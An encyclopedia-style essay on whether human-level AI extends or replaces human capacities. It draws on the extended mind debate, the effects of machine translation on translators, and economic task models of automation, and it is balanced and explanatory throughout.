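# Whether human-level AI would replace or continue human capacities

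## What human-level AI is and what it might do to human capacities

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a capable person. Some people expect it to extend human abilities, as writing and calculators did. Others expect it to take over the roles in which people use those abilities, or to become humanity's successor. These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different abilities or different holders of the same ability. It therefore helps to specify both the capacity and its bearer. A capacity is an ability that a person, group or species has and can exercise, such as the ability to translate contracts, as distinct from its output, such as a translated contract. The bearer is whoever has the capacity, whether one person, a profession, a society or the species.

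### Human-level and human-like

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that researchers often use "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) interchangeably. Definitions differ enough that the same machine can meet one and fail another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people and converts the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where only parity across the whole range counts as a pass. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the models of 2025 failed this standard because they scored high on knowledge but were seriously weak in long-term memory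 storage. A definition that requires only "most" tasks is more lenient, since one bad gap need not disqualify a machine. The lenient version is probably more useful for questions about human roles, because an employer can often work around a single weakness.

The words "at least" also matter, because a machine that reached the human level in its weakest areas would almost certainly be far above it in others. *Human ≠ AGI* imagines a company that unveils an AI unable to multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and defends it as strictly human-level because most people cannot do these things either. Nobody would want such a product. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so is a poor standard of generality. That may be right about the word "general", but it does little to weaken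 the comparison with people when the question is whether a machine could do what people now do.

Human-like AI is AI built to resemble a human mind in its manner, motives or inner life, whatever its level of ability. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes thinking the way humans do from thinking as well as they do, and notes that a machine can do either without the other. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods no human uses. Such a program would be human-level at that task without being human-like. The same paper gives reasons for wanting human-like AI that don't depend on the machine being especially able: people can more easily predict a partner that reasons as they do, and researchers could use human-like systems to simulate people.

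Much of the dispute about AI and human capacities confuses whether a machine can do a job with whether it has a mind. People argue that a machine cannot take over a job because it lacks feeling, or that it must have a mind because it does the job well. Neither inference holds without further argument.

### Vallor's objection

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the vocabulary of levels is part of the problem. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She was criticising the word "superhuman", but the argument also applies to "human-level". Defining the level by task performance leaves out what matters about being human, and people who grow used to this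 measure may come to think less of themselves. Vallor writes of a "growing devaluation of human agency and autonomy".

The usual reply is that a performance definition makes no claim about worth, just as a chess rating ranks players by their results without ranking them as people. Calling a machine human-level in this sense means only that it can do the tasks. It leaves open whether the machine feels anything and whether human life ever got its value from such tasks.

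This answers the logical part of the objection but not Vallor's worry about rhetoric, which concerns how a label affects the people who hear it. No careful definition can settle that. The features she lists as missing also differ in whether a test could detect them. Empathy and moral intelligence can be observed partly in performance, as when a nurse calms a frightened patient. A test of "most mental tasks" that left out such work would fall short of its own standard. No score on a task, however, can establish consciousness or rule it out.

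### Two aims at the start of the field

The hopes of matching human thought and of raising human ability both go back to the early years of computing. The mathematician Alan Turing set out the first in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The game rewards likeness to a human as much as ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. Turing conceded that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what a man does, and he called this objection to the game "a very strong one". Still, he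 hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study of the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Machines could converse like humans before they had general ability. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked that AI had passed the Turing test, as most people understand it, and that daily life had gone on much as before.

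In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working day and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He was the only subject, and he admitted that his record might not be typical. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that machines take over this preparatory work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He distinguished this partnership from older machinery that extended the operator's arm or eye, and from automation, in which the men who remain "are there more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and that the interim might last 10 years or 500.

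The engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the second aim its fullest statement in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve a whole system: a trained human being together with tools, language and methods. His main illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer as "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

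In late 2026, work at AI laboratories somewhat resembles Licklider's arrangement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours unaided in October, double the 23% in March. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step work on their own. Their success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the success rate across all research would probably be lower. People also still decide what needs doing while agents take on bounded pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and high-level planning is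 a small part of what the agents do. On these figures, the agents reach the human level in some kinds of research work but not in others.

### Extension, replacement, succession and continuity

AI might relate to human capacities in four ways. The first two, extension and replacement, correspond to Licklider's contrast between helping the operator and doing without him. In extension, a machine adds to what a person can do while the person still exercises the ability. In replacement, a machine takes over a role, and the person who filled it is no longer needed there. That person may keep the ability, at least for a time, and lose only the opportunity to use it.

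Succession means that AI takes humanity's place as the main holder of power, knowledge or value in the world. Successionists believe that this would be good, or that people should not resist it. Succession need not involve anyone's death. One dispute in 2026 was about whether people should deliberately hand society's decisions to AI and go on living under that arrangement. Continuity means that something, such as a person, a lineage, a culture or a set of values, persists through change. It can accompany any of the other relations. A successor might carry on human values or discard them, and a profession can keep its name while the skill behind it disappears.

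### One translator, four bearers

How a machine affects a human capacity depends on whose capacity it is. AI translation is a good example because it has been widely used for long enough to affect the capacities of several parties at once.

AI can extend an established translator's abilities. Anna, the 38-year-old founder of a Chinese translation company, is one of four translators featured in 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (roughly, "The narrow road of young translators", 2026). She regards AI as a tool for efficiency and has moved her company towards medical work. She still uses her own skills, but on harder material than before. She thinks AI cannot yet take over confidential meetings or handle surprises in a live discussion. Clients pay up to 8,000 yuan for a full day of such interpreting. Her company's income halved during the pandemic but has since recovered to 600,000 or 700,000 yuan a year, close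 to its earlier level.

The same feature reports that AI can now do 95% of ordinary written translation. Rates for written work have fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, and beginners are offered 30 or 40. Clients want translators with years of experience, but there are fewer of the low-paid jobs where newcomers used to gain it. A profession keeps its capacity only by training new members, so AI can weaken Anna's profession even while it extends her own ability.

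Four interviews cannot show how common this is, and the wider figures are mixed. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”* (樊, 2026), a newspaper report from Beijing, gives figures that the head of a translation school took from a survey of the Chinese industry. Machines alone deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs, and people edit machine drafts in about 40%. China's translation workforce, at roughly 6.9 million, is still growing by 0.9% a year. In the United States, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment declined in areas where more people took up Google Translate. The underlying study compared 695 local labour markets and checked the result with an instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence. Nationally, the early effect looks more like stalled growth than collapse. FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times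 column, dates the slowdown to around 2010 and adds that translator numbers have fallen more recently.

Editing machine translations falls between extending a translator's abilities and replacing them. The editor still uses her judgement of both languages but no longer composes the text. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translators dislike the work and that it is often poorly paid.

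People who speak only one language gain the most from machine translation. Google Translate alone has over a billion users a month and translates about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). Even the much weaker systems of the 2010s had measurable effects. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) cites a 17–21% rise in US exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America after the site introduced machine translation in 2014. Language barriers can also keep people out of the careers they trained for. *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (2020) describes immigrants to the United States who relied on translation apps and still worked far below their training, including an aeronautical engineer who did maintenance and yard work.

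Machine translation extends the user's capacity to trade, work or ask for help among speakers of another language. It does not give her the capacity to translate, which she never had and which the machine exercises for her, unless one accepts the extended mind thesis, on which a tool can count as part of its user's mind. Her lack of that capacity matters when a translation goes wrong. A professional translator asks for a brief stating what the text is for and who will read it, but *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) observes that many users of machine translation may not realise that this matters. A user who reads only one of the languages also cannot check the output against the original. Colliander reports experts' warnings that important errors become harder to find as machine translations sound more natural.

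Humanity's capacity to deal across languages has clearly grown, but the number of people who can do so without a machine may shrink. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills across jobs in general, although employers' demand is only an indirect sign of how many people will keep learning languages. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* raises the further risk that, if communities that depend heavily on translation use machines for important texts, the dominant languages in the training data could impoverish their own. This would be replacement on a large scale, but it would fall well short of succession, because machines could do all the world's translating while people went on deciding what to write and which agreements to sign.

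## When a machine extends a human mind

A person who reads a contract through machine translation has gained the capacity to translate only if the software is part of her mind. Most people would say that the mind ends at the skull and that the software is a tool. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind, as literally as a region of her brain is, if it plays the right role in her thinking.

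This would be the strongest form of extension. When a machine helps someone think, her own ability includes what the machine does only if the machine is part of her mind. If it is, some apparent losses of human capacity would really be gains. Whether those losses are real therefore depends on how strict the conditions are for a machine to count as part of someone's mind.

### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

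The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in *The extended mind* (1998). They began with the video game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit into a slot. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to work out whether the shape fits, as well as to position it.

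Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. Few people would deny that the implant's work was part of her thinking. The button does the same kind of computation, but outside her head. This comparison supports what Clark later called the parity principle, the idea that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking for as long as it does that job.

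Their main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

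1. Stored information counts as a person's belief because of the role it plays in guiding her reasoning and action, wherever it is stored.
2. The address in Inga's memory plays this role, so she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when she is not thinking about it.
3. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him in every respect that matters to belief.
4. Otto therefore believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when the notebook is closed.
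5. This belief consists partly of marks on paper outside his body.
6. So part of a person's mind can lie outside her body.

Clark and Chalmers's conclusion covers stored beliefs, and their Tetris example covers some kinds of processing. They allowed that conscious experience might depend on the brain alone.

A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. Clark and Chalmers replied that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that the address is in her memory and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. The reply is persuasive as long as Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, but it would fail for someone who often forgot to open their notebook.

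For this reason the thesis comes with conditions. Clark gives three in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the paper. The resource must be reliably available, and the person must typically use it. She must be able to get the information easily when she needs it. She must also accept it more or less automatically, trusting it about as much as a clear memory. By these standards, Clark ruled out a book in his home library. He also ruled out Google on a phone, which fails the condition on trust. Other people usually don't qualify either. In the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers added that Otto had consciously accepted each entry in the past and that it was in his notebook for that reason, but they thought this feature might not be necessary.

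### Coupling, control and unlimited spread

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark's view rests on a fallacy, because two things can interact closely without one being part of the other. They joked that, on his view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to it but are not part of it. In the same way, Otto's constant use of his notebook shows that it affects his thinking, but not that it is part of his mind.

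In a reply printed after their chapter, Clark agreed that pencils do not think. But a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, and nobody concludes that it lies outside the monkey's mind. He thought the sensible question was when an object becomes part of a larger system that thinks, and the conditions on availability, access and trust were meant to answer it. This rebuts the charge of a simple fallacy, since Clark and Chalmers never claimed that every kind of coupling was enough, but it does not show that their conditions pick out the right kind. Adams and Maher also reject the charge of fallacy in *Cognitive Spread*, but they add the requirement that the system as a whole take responsibility for what it means and says.

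Adams and Aizawa held that thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike that of a written word, does not come from convention. They also held that the brain processes information on different principles from those of any known tool. Clark answered the point about meaning by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed text in their brains and read them later. Most people would count that store as part of the Martian mind, even though the words in it get their meaning from convention.

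The point about processing has held up less well. To show that devices work differently from brains, Adams and Aizawa pointed out that phones and personal computers could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Phones now do both. Adams and Aizawa could still be right, because a language model might produce fluent sentences by processes quite unlike a brain's. But they can no longer argue for the difference by citing what the devices can't do.

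Another objection, from the philosopher Keith Butler, is that the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does, whatever notes she consults. Clark replied in *Memento's Revenge* by applying the same standard inside the head. If only the frontal lobes made final decisions, that standard would place a person's long-term memories outside her mind, which is absurd. This reply works well enough for a notebook, since neither a notebook nor a memory store decides anything, but it is weaker for a machine that proposes plans and carries them out.

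Many critics also worry that the mind would spread without limit. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the whole internet may be part of everyone's. Clark and Chalmers answered that the internet would fail several of their conditions for most people. They also held that borderline cases need not have a definite answer, and that this does not cast doubt on the clear ones.

*Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) makes two objections to Clark and Chalmers's idea of the extended mind. It compares a mind spread over people and devices to a migraine spread over the US government, and it argues that anyone can define "cognition" as widely or narrowly as they like. The migraine comparison doesn't count against Clark and Chalmers, because they made no claim about feelings. The objection about definitions is harder to answer, because how we judge a doubtful case does depend on how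 closely we require it to resemble ordinary memory. Clark's best defence is that narrow definitions have problems too. Limiting the mind to conscious thought would exclude nearly everything a person knows at any given moment.

Vagueness about where a mind ends causes only limited problems for assessing human capacities. An employer or a teacher can still get useful answers about what a person can do with and without her tools.

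### Outsourcing a task and gaining new ways to think

Work on AI has mostly shifted from asking where the mind ends to studying how people use the machine. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to a person and enables or improves her cognition, and whose benefit disappears entirely when it is removed. They acknowledge that losing it may leave her worse off than before she used it, because her own ability can decline while she relies on it. Drugs that improve concentration do not count because they act inside the brain, and a learned rule of thumb does not count because she keeps it after the teacher leaves.

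A simple notation distinguishes three relations between a person *A* and a tool or system *E*. *A[E]* is a person extended by a tool, a single agent with more resources. *A + E* is a person and a system working together as two parties. *A ← E* means that the system has replaced the person.

Translation software can fit more than one of these descriptions. Someone who has it translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. Someone who knows a little of both languages can work with the software passage by passage, learn where it tends to fail and correct lines that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold counted this as extension and thought the pairing could do much better than the person or the software alone. They called the machine's lack of autonomy "crucial" to extension, because an autonomous system would be a collaborator. A user who studies the output and picks up better turns of phrase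 has also learned something she can use without the software.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account also avoids a weakness in the parity principle, under which a process counts as thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened in the head. That principle is hard to apply to a tool that does something no brain could do. They do not require an extender to resemble a brain process, so it can give a person abilities she never had.

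Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguish outsourcing from what they call cognitive transformation. In outsourcing, a person gives a computer a problem and takes its answer. In cognitive transformation, the computer gives her new operations and representations to think with. Descartes gave mathematicians new ways to think in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry in algebra. Skilled users of the image editor Photoshop have thoughts about layers and "clone stamps" that nobody could have had before such programs existed.

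Their example from AI is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels in its image. To make a tool for bolding, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The software averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. It can then add a small or large multiple of the difference to any other font to make it bolder. The tool also adjusts the shapes of letters as it thickens their lines. When the letter "A" gets heavier, for example, the crossbar moves down to keep the enclosed space open, as it would in a professional designer's work.

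No one wrote that rule into the program, and a user who plays with the tool may start to notice the enclosed space herself. But the tool was crude and often dropped the tail of a capital "Q". A similar method for editing faces made them look more feminine when the user asked only for a smile, because the training data had more smiling women than smiling men. So a user can learn a model's errors along with the useful patterns it reveals.

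Transformation is the most attractive account of how AI could enlarge human capacities, because the user keeps part of what she gains. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) cites maps and Arabic numerals as tools that people can take into their own thinking. But transformation may become rarer as AI improves. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that people may be unable to take in many of the concepts that more powerful systems create, even with great progress in explaining them. Carter and Nielsen accept that machines may one day exceed humans at all or most mental tasks. They think learning new ways to think would still be worthwhile, just as people enjoy learning to play chess well even though machines play it better.

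### Five test cases

The three conditions give different results for a notebook, a calculator, a chat assistant, an agent and a colleague.

| Resource | Reliably available? | Easy to use? | Trusted without checking? | Most plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of his mind, if any object is |
| Calculator | If always carried | Yes | Usually | Extends his calculating |
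| Chat assistant consulted step by step | Usually | Yes | Not by a careful user | An extender that fails the 1998 conditions |
| Agent that returns finished work | Usually | Yes | Depends on the user | Outsourcing |
| Human colleague | Sometimes | Varies | Rarely | A separate mind, with rare exceptions |

Clark and Chalmers based their conditions for extending a mind on Otto's notebook, so it meets them. An ordinary notebook usually does not. For example, a person who writes down an address and then tells a friend "I don't know" without looking it up is not using the notebook as a memory.

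Gertler, a critic of the extended mind thesis, describes the kind of calculator that best suits it, one that someone keeps clipped to her at all times and uses consistently. Phones have since made this normal. But a calculator computes answers that its owner has never seen, whereas Otto's notebook returns what he already accepted, so the calculator is best understood as part of a process, like the button in Tetris. Hernández-Orallo and Vold remark that its owner has to learn only the buttons. She still decides which numbers to multiply and why, and the calculator extends that ability.

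A chat assistant is a harder case. It is usually at hand and easy to ask, but the classical test also requires its user to endorse what it says automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls automatic endorsement the main way in which teams of people and AI go wrong. The test would therefore count the assistant as part of the minds of the people who use it worst, those who believe everything it says, and exclude it for careful users who check its answers. The paper concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended" and prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, which does not require automatic trust.

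One could repair the classical test by requiring that the person have good reason to trust the resource. Otto has good reason to trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, and a calculator's owner has good reason because calculators almost never get sums wrong. A chat assistant would then qualify only on subjects where it had proved about as dependable as its user's own memory. People do not check every memory either, and Clark never required a resource to be beyond doubt. He did hold that if Otto began to suspect tampering and checked each entry, the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind while the suspicion lasted.

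Other recent work is more favourable to AI assistants. Clark (2025) writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. His claim is about people in general, and a chatbot could contribute to such a hybrid without holding any of its user's beliefs.

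*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a system someone repeatedly relies on to develop ideas may, under some conditions, take part in her thinking, whether or not it understands anything. It also argues that even if the system is only scaffolding for her thinking, whoever disrupts it owes her a justification in proportion to what she loses. This seems right, and it means that a company's duties when it withdraws a model don't depend on philosophers agreeing about where the mind ends.

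Some uses are hard to classify because the user did not fully intend the result. If a novelist accepts a sentence from an assistant, likes where it leads and changes her plot, it is unclear whose idea the new plot was. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for such processes, which lie between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person.

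The agent presents the reverse of the assistant's problem with trust. Someone who accepts an agent's report unread may satisfy all three conditions, since the agent is available, easy to use and trusted, even though her own thinking stopped when she gave the instruction. The conditions were written for a store of information and do not address who does the reasoning. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account more sensibly treats a task handed over whole and returned finished as outsourced, like the novel in their translation example.

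Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could be part of someone's extended mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, they thought, one partner's memory could serve the other as Otto's notebook served him, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. An ordinary colleague is different, because people weigh her opinions before accepting them and she has purposes of her own. Two colleagues can achieve more together than either could alone without extending either one's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write this relation as *A + E*.

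### A machine that could do the whole task

Someone using a notebook to plan a museum trip still has to do the planning, and someone using a calculator still has to decide what to add up. A human-level machine could often do the whole task for them. The hardest question for the extended mind thesis is whether such a machine can still be part of its user's mind, and both answers have some support.

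The case for counting a powerful machine as part of a person's mind rests on the idea that its role in her thinking matters more than any abilities she leaves unused. Someone who asks a powerful model only for synonyms is using it as a thesaurus, whatever else it could do. Hernández-Orallo's *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age* considers a future in which AI has every human skill, and takes an extended mind perspective because there may soon be no jobs that AI cannot do. Clark's answer to Butler also supports inclusion. If a person can have a mind without any single part of her brain being in charge, it is unclear why a part outside the brain should be disqualified for being very capable. She might even have more reason to let such a machine into her thinking than to rely on a notebook, since it can respond to what she is trying to do.

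The opposing case begins with Clark's own defence against Adams and Aizawa. He compared the pencil to a neuron, which cannot think and so can only be part of something that does. The comparison fails for a machine that can do the whole task itself. Such a machine already looks like a complete system, and coupling it to a person may produce a pair rather than one person with a tool. *The synthetic position* makes the related point that earlier digital technology stored information or connected people to each other, whereas a language model is itself a partner in conversation. Its user has to answer it as she would answer a colleague, which she does not do with her own memory.

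We can accept this without calling the machine a second mind, since a service can do someone's work without having a mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* raises the more modest possibility that AI lets people behave *as if* their natural intelligence had improved. That description fits the reader of the translated contract well.

The case for inclusion is stronger for some uses than its critics allow, but it depends on what the person does. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition is based on what is lost when the machine is taken away. When the machine could do the whole task, it also helps to consider what would be lost without the person. Suppose a lawyer drafts an argument, asks a model for objections one at a time, rejects most of them for reasons she can give and rewrites the draft to meet the rest. Without her, the argument would have been different. If another lawyer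 sends the same model the case file and signs what comes back, her only contribution is the signature. The model extends the first lawyer's ability but does the second lawyer's work for her, although its own abilities are the same in both cases.

The first lawyer still exercises her ability even if the model would have written a better brief on its own. So a machine can extend a person's mind even when it outperforms her. But its superiority removes one of the usual signs of extension, which is that the person and the tool do better together than the tool does alone. Without that advantage, a client has much less reason to pay for the lawyer.

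Treating a machine as an extension of someone's mind also affects who is responsible when it makes mistakes. If a doctor and her diagnostic system count as one extended person, she would plausibly answer for its errors, and the manufacturer's responsibility may shrink. Hernández-Orallo and Vold foresaw that companies might exploit this by putting an "extended" human wherever the law forbids an autonomous system. That person could approve everything the machine produced without contributing anything, and so be responsible for its work while thinking less than she did before using it.

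## When a machine replaces human work

A machine has replaced a person in a role if the work would continue after she left, with nobody hired in her place, to a standard that the people who rely on it accept. A lawyer who signs whatever a model sends back may therefore have been replaced even though she still has a job. But if the court accepts only briefs signed by a qualified person, the model has not quite replaced her, because someone would still have to sign them.

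This definition concerns roles, and most roles contain many tasks. A translator whose software looks up terminology for her has lost a task but kept her role. Replacement doesn't require dismissals. If ten people used to handle a firm's complaints and three now do it with software, the software has replaced seven people, even if all seven left by choice and the firm never hired successors.

### Enhancement, replacement and displacement

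In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to do some human cognitive labour, so even an abacus can qualify. She then asks how the relationship affects the people in it.

Enhancement benefits the user. An abacus is useless without someone who can work the beads, and using one improves mental arithmetic. Replacement, in Guest's sense, is neutral because the machine takes over the labour and leaves the user's abilities roughly as they were. A calculator does this for an adult who can already add, although Guest remarks in passing that this case may be enhancement. Displacement is harmful because it erodes skills and hides the human labour behind the machine. For a child who has not learned to add, the same calculator is mostly displacement, because it lets her avoid learning.

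Guest's historical cases are more contentious. "Computer" was once a job title, and in the last century many computers were women. Katherine Johnson, one of NASA's human computers, checked a trajectory calculated by an electronic computer and found it correct. Guest classes the move to digital computers as displacement, partly because the historical record left these women out and partly because a person who calculates ballistic trajectories can also question their purpose. She also classes garment factories as displacement. They made clothes cheap but often relied on badly treated workers, and customers gave up even the simple skill of altering their clothes.

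The alarm clock, however, counts as neutral replacement. It automated the trade of knocker-uppers such as Mary Smith, who in 1931 woke the dockers of Limehouse, in London, with a peashooter. "Neutral" fairly describes the clock's effect on the minds of sleepers, but it leaves out what happened to the knocker-uppers. Economists would say that the clock displaced them, because in economics displacement means only that a task moves from people to machines, whether or not this is harmful.

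Guest always classes essay writing by language models, image generation and chatbot companionship as displacement. That seems too sweeping given her own account of the calculator, whose relation to its user depends on what the user already knows. Her point about hidden labour is stronger. Low-paid workers refine chatbots' output, so a company that replaces its staff with a chatbot may have moved part of the work out of sight. Still, much of that labour is done once, to build the system, while the staff had to repeat theirs for every customer.

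### Whether replacing intelligence is a category mistake

Another objection is that intelligence is not the kind of thing a machine could take over. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that attributing general intelligence, agency or sentience to language models is the same category mistake in each case. A category mistake attributes to something a property that its kind cannot have, such as a colour to the number seven. Fenoglio thinks that these properties belong to human communicative practice, in which people make claims, defend them and answer for them.

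He describes three conditions that hold whenever a person uses a language model: only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. He argues that more capable models would not change these conditions, because accountability is a position in a social practice and no test of behaviour can show that a system occupies it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

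A machine can replace someone in a role without having what that person had, even if Fenoglio is right and "replacing human intelligence" is a confused phrase. Alarm clocks took over Mrs Smith's work of waking dockers, although a docker who overslept could complain to her and nobody can hold a clock to account. Fenoglio says that his framework implies no restriction on deploying AI. One person can be accountable for many machines, so all three conditions could hold in a firm that had dismissed everyone except a single manager.

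His argument does matter for roles that consist largely of being accountable for something, such as judge, auditor or the lawyer who signs the brief. A machine cannot take over these roles until the law or the clients allow it. The number of people this protects, and their pay, depend on how much human accountability each piece of machine work requires.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes when a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements when it raises that demand. Cheap computing can be a substitute for a bookkeeper's arithmetic and a complement to her advice. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the danger of focusing too much on building substitutes the "Turing Trap."

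Suppose an agent does an hour's work for $6 of computing, and the result is identical to what an analyst produces for $40. Firms that switch to the agent can undercut those that keep paying $40, so either pay for this work falls towards $6 or firms stop hiring people to do it. Pay can stay a little higher if the agent brings other costs. For example, if each hour of its work needs $4 of checking, a firm can pay an analyst up to $10 without spending more than it would on the agent. This limit does not depend on the analyst's skill or the cost of her training, though contracts, habit and regulation can delay the fall in pay.

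Now suppose a full report takes ten hours and used to cost $400 in labour. The agent can do the first nine hours for $54 in computing, but clients insist that a person spend the last hour questioning the conclusions and taking responsibility for them. If competition keeps profits low, the rest of the price goes to that person.

Her pay then depends on how many reports clients want and how many people can do that final hour. A hundred analysts who used to write 100 reports in ten hours can now finish 1,000. If clients will buy all 1,000 at $154 each, the human hour pays $100, two and a half times the old rate. If they will buy that many only at $74, it pays $20. Analysts earn more than before only if the price stays above $94. If clients instead trust only ten of the hundred with the final hour, output stays at 100 reports and the price can stay at $400. Those ten then earn $346 an hour, and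 the other ninety have no work.

So being a necessary complement can raise someone's pay a great deal, but the higher pay can end abruptly. Once an agent can do the tenth hour to the clients' satisfaction, the whole report costs $60 in computing, and the value of the human hour falls to $6.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended this kind of reasoning to whole economies in papers published in 2018 and 2019. In their task model, production consists of many tasks, and each goes to whichever of a worker or a machine can do it more cheaply. When a machine becomes cheaper at a task, demand for labour changes through three channels:

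- **Displacement.** Workers lose the task, which lowers demand for their labour.
- **Productivity gains.** Costs fall, so customers buy more of the product or have money left for other things. This raises demand for labour in tasks that people still do.
- **New tasks.** Firms create work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage, such as supervising automated processes.

Whether workers gain overall depends on the size of the last two. So mediocre machines can be worse for workers than excellent ones. If an hour of the analyst's work costs $40, a machine that does it for $38 displaces her as completely as one that does it for $6, but it saves only $2 that could create demand for labour elsewhere.

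New tasks have been a reason for optimism about earlier technology, because a machine built for one job could not do them and people were still needed. Human-level AI weakens that reason, because it could probably do most new tasks too, perhaps as soon as they appeared.

### Restrepo's economy without necessary workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes the task model to its limit. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work through machines that computers control. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without bound, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. The quantity of any kind of work is

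*X = L + Q/α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing spent on that work and *α* is the computing needed to match one unit of labour. Nothing here requires a person. If *L* falls to zero, more computing can make up the difference.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the quantity of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

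In this model, AI does all the bottleneck work in the long run, though people may do some of it as well. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, because so many people are available for it that their wages are too low to justify using computing power instead.

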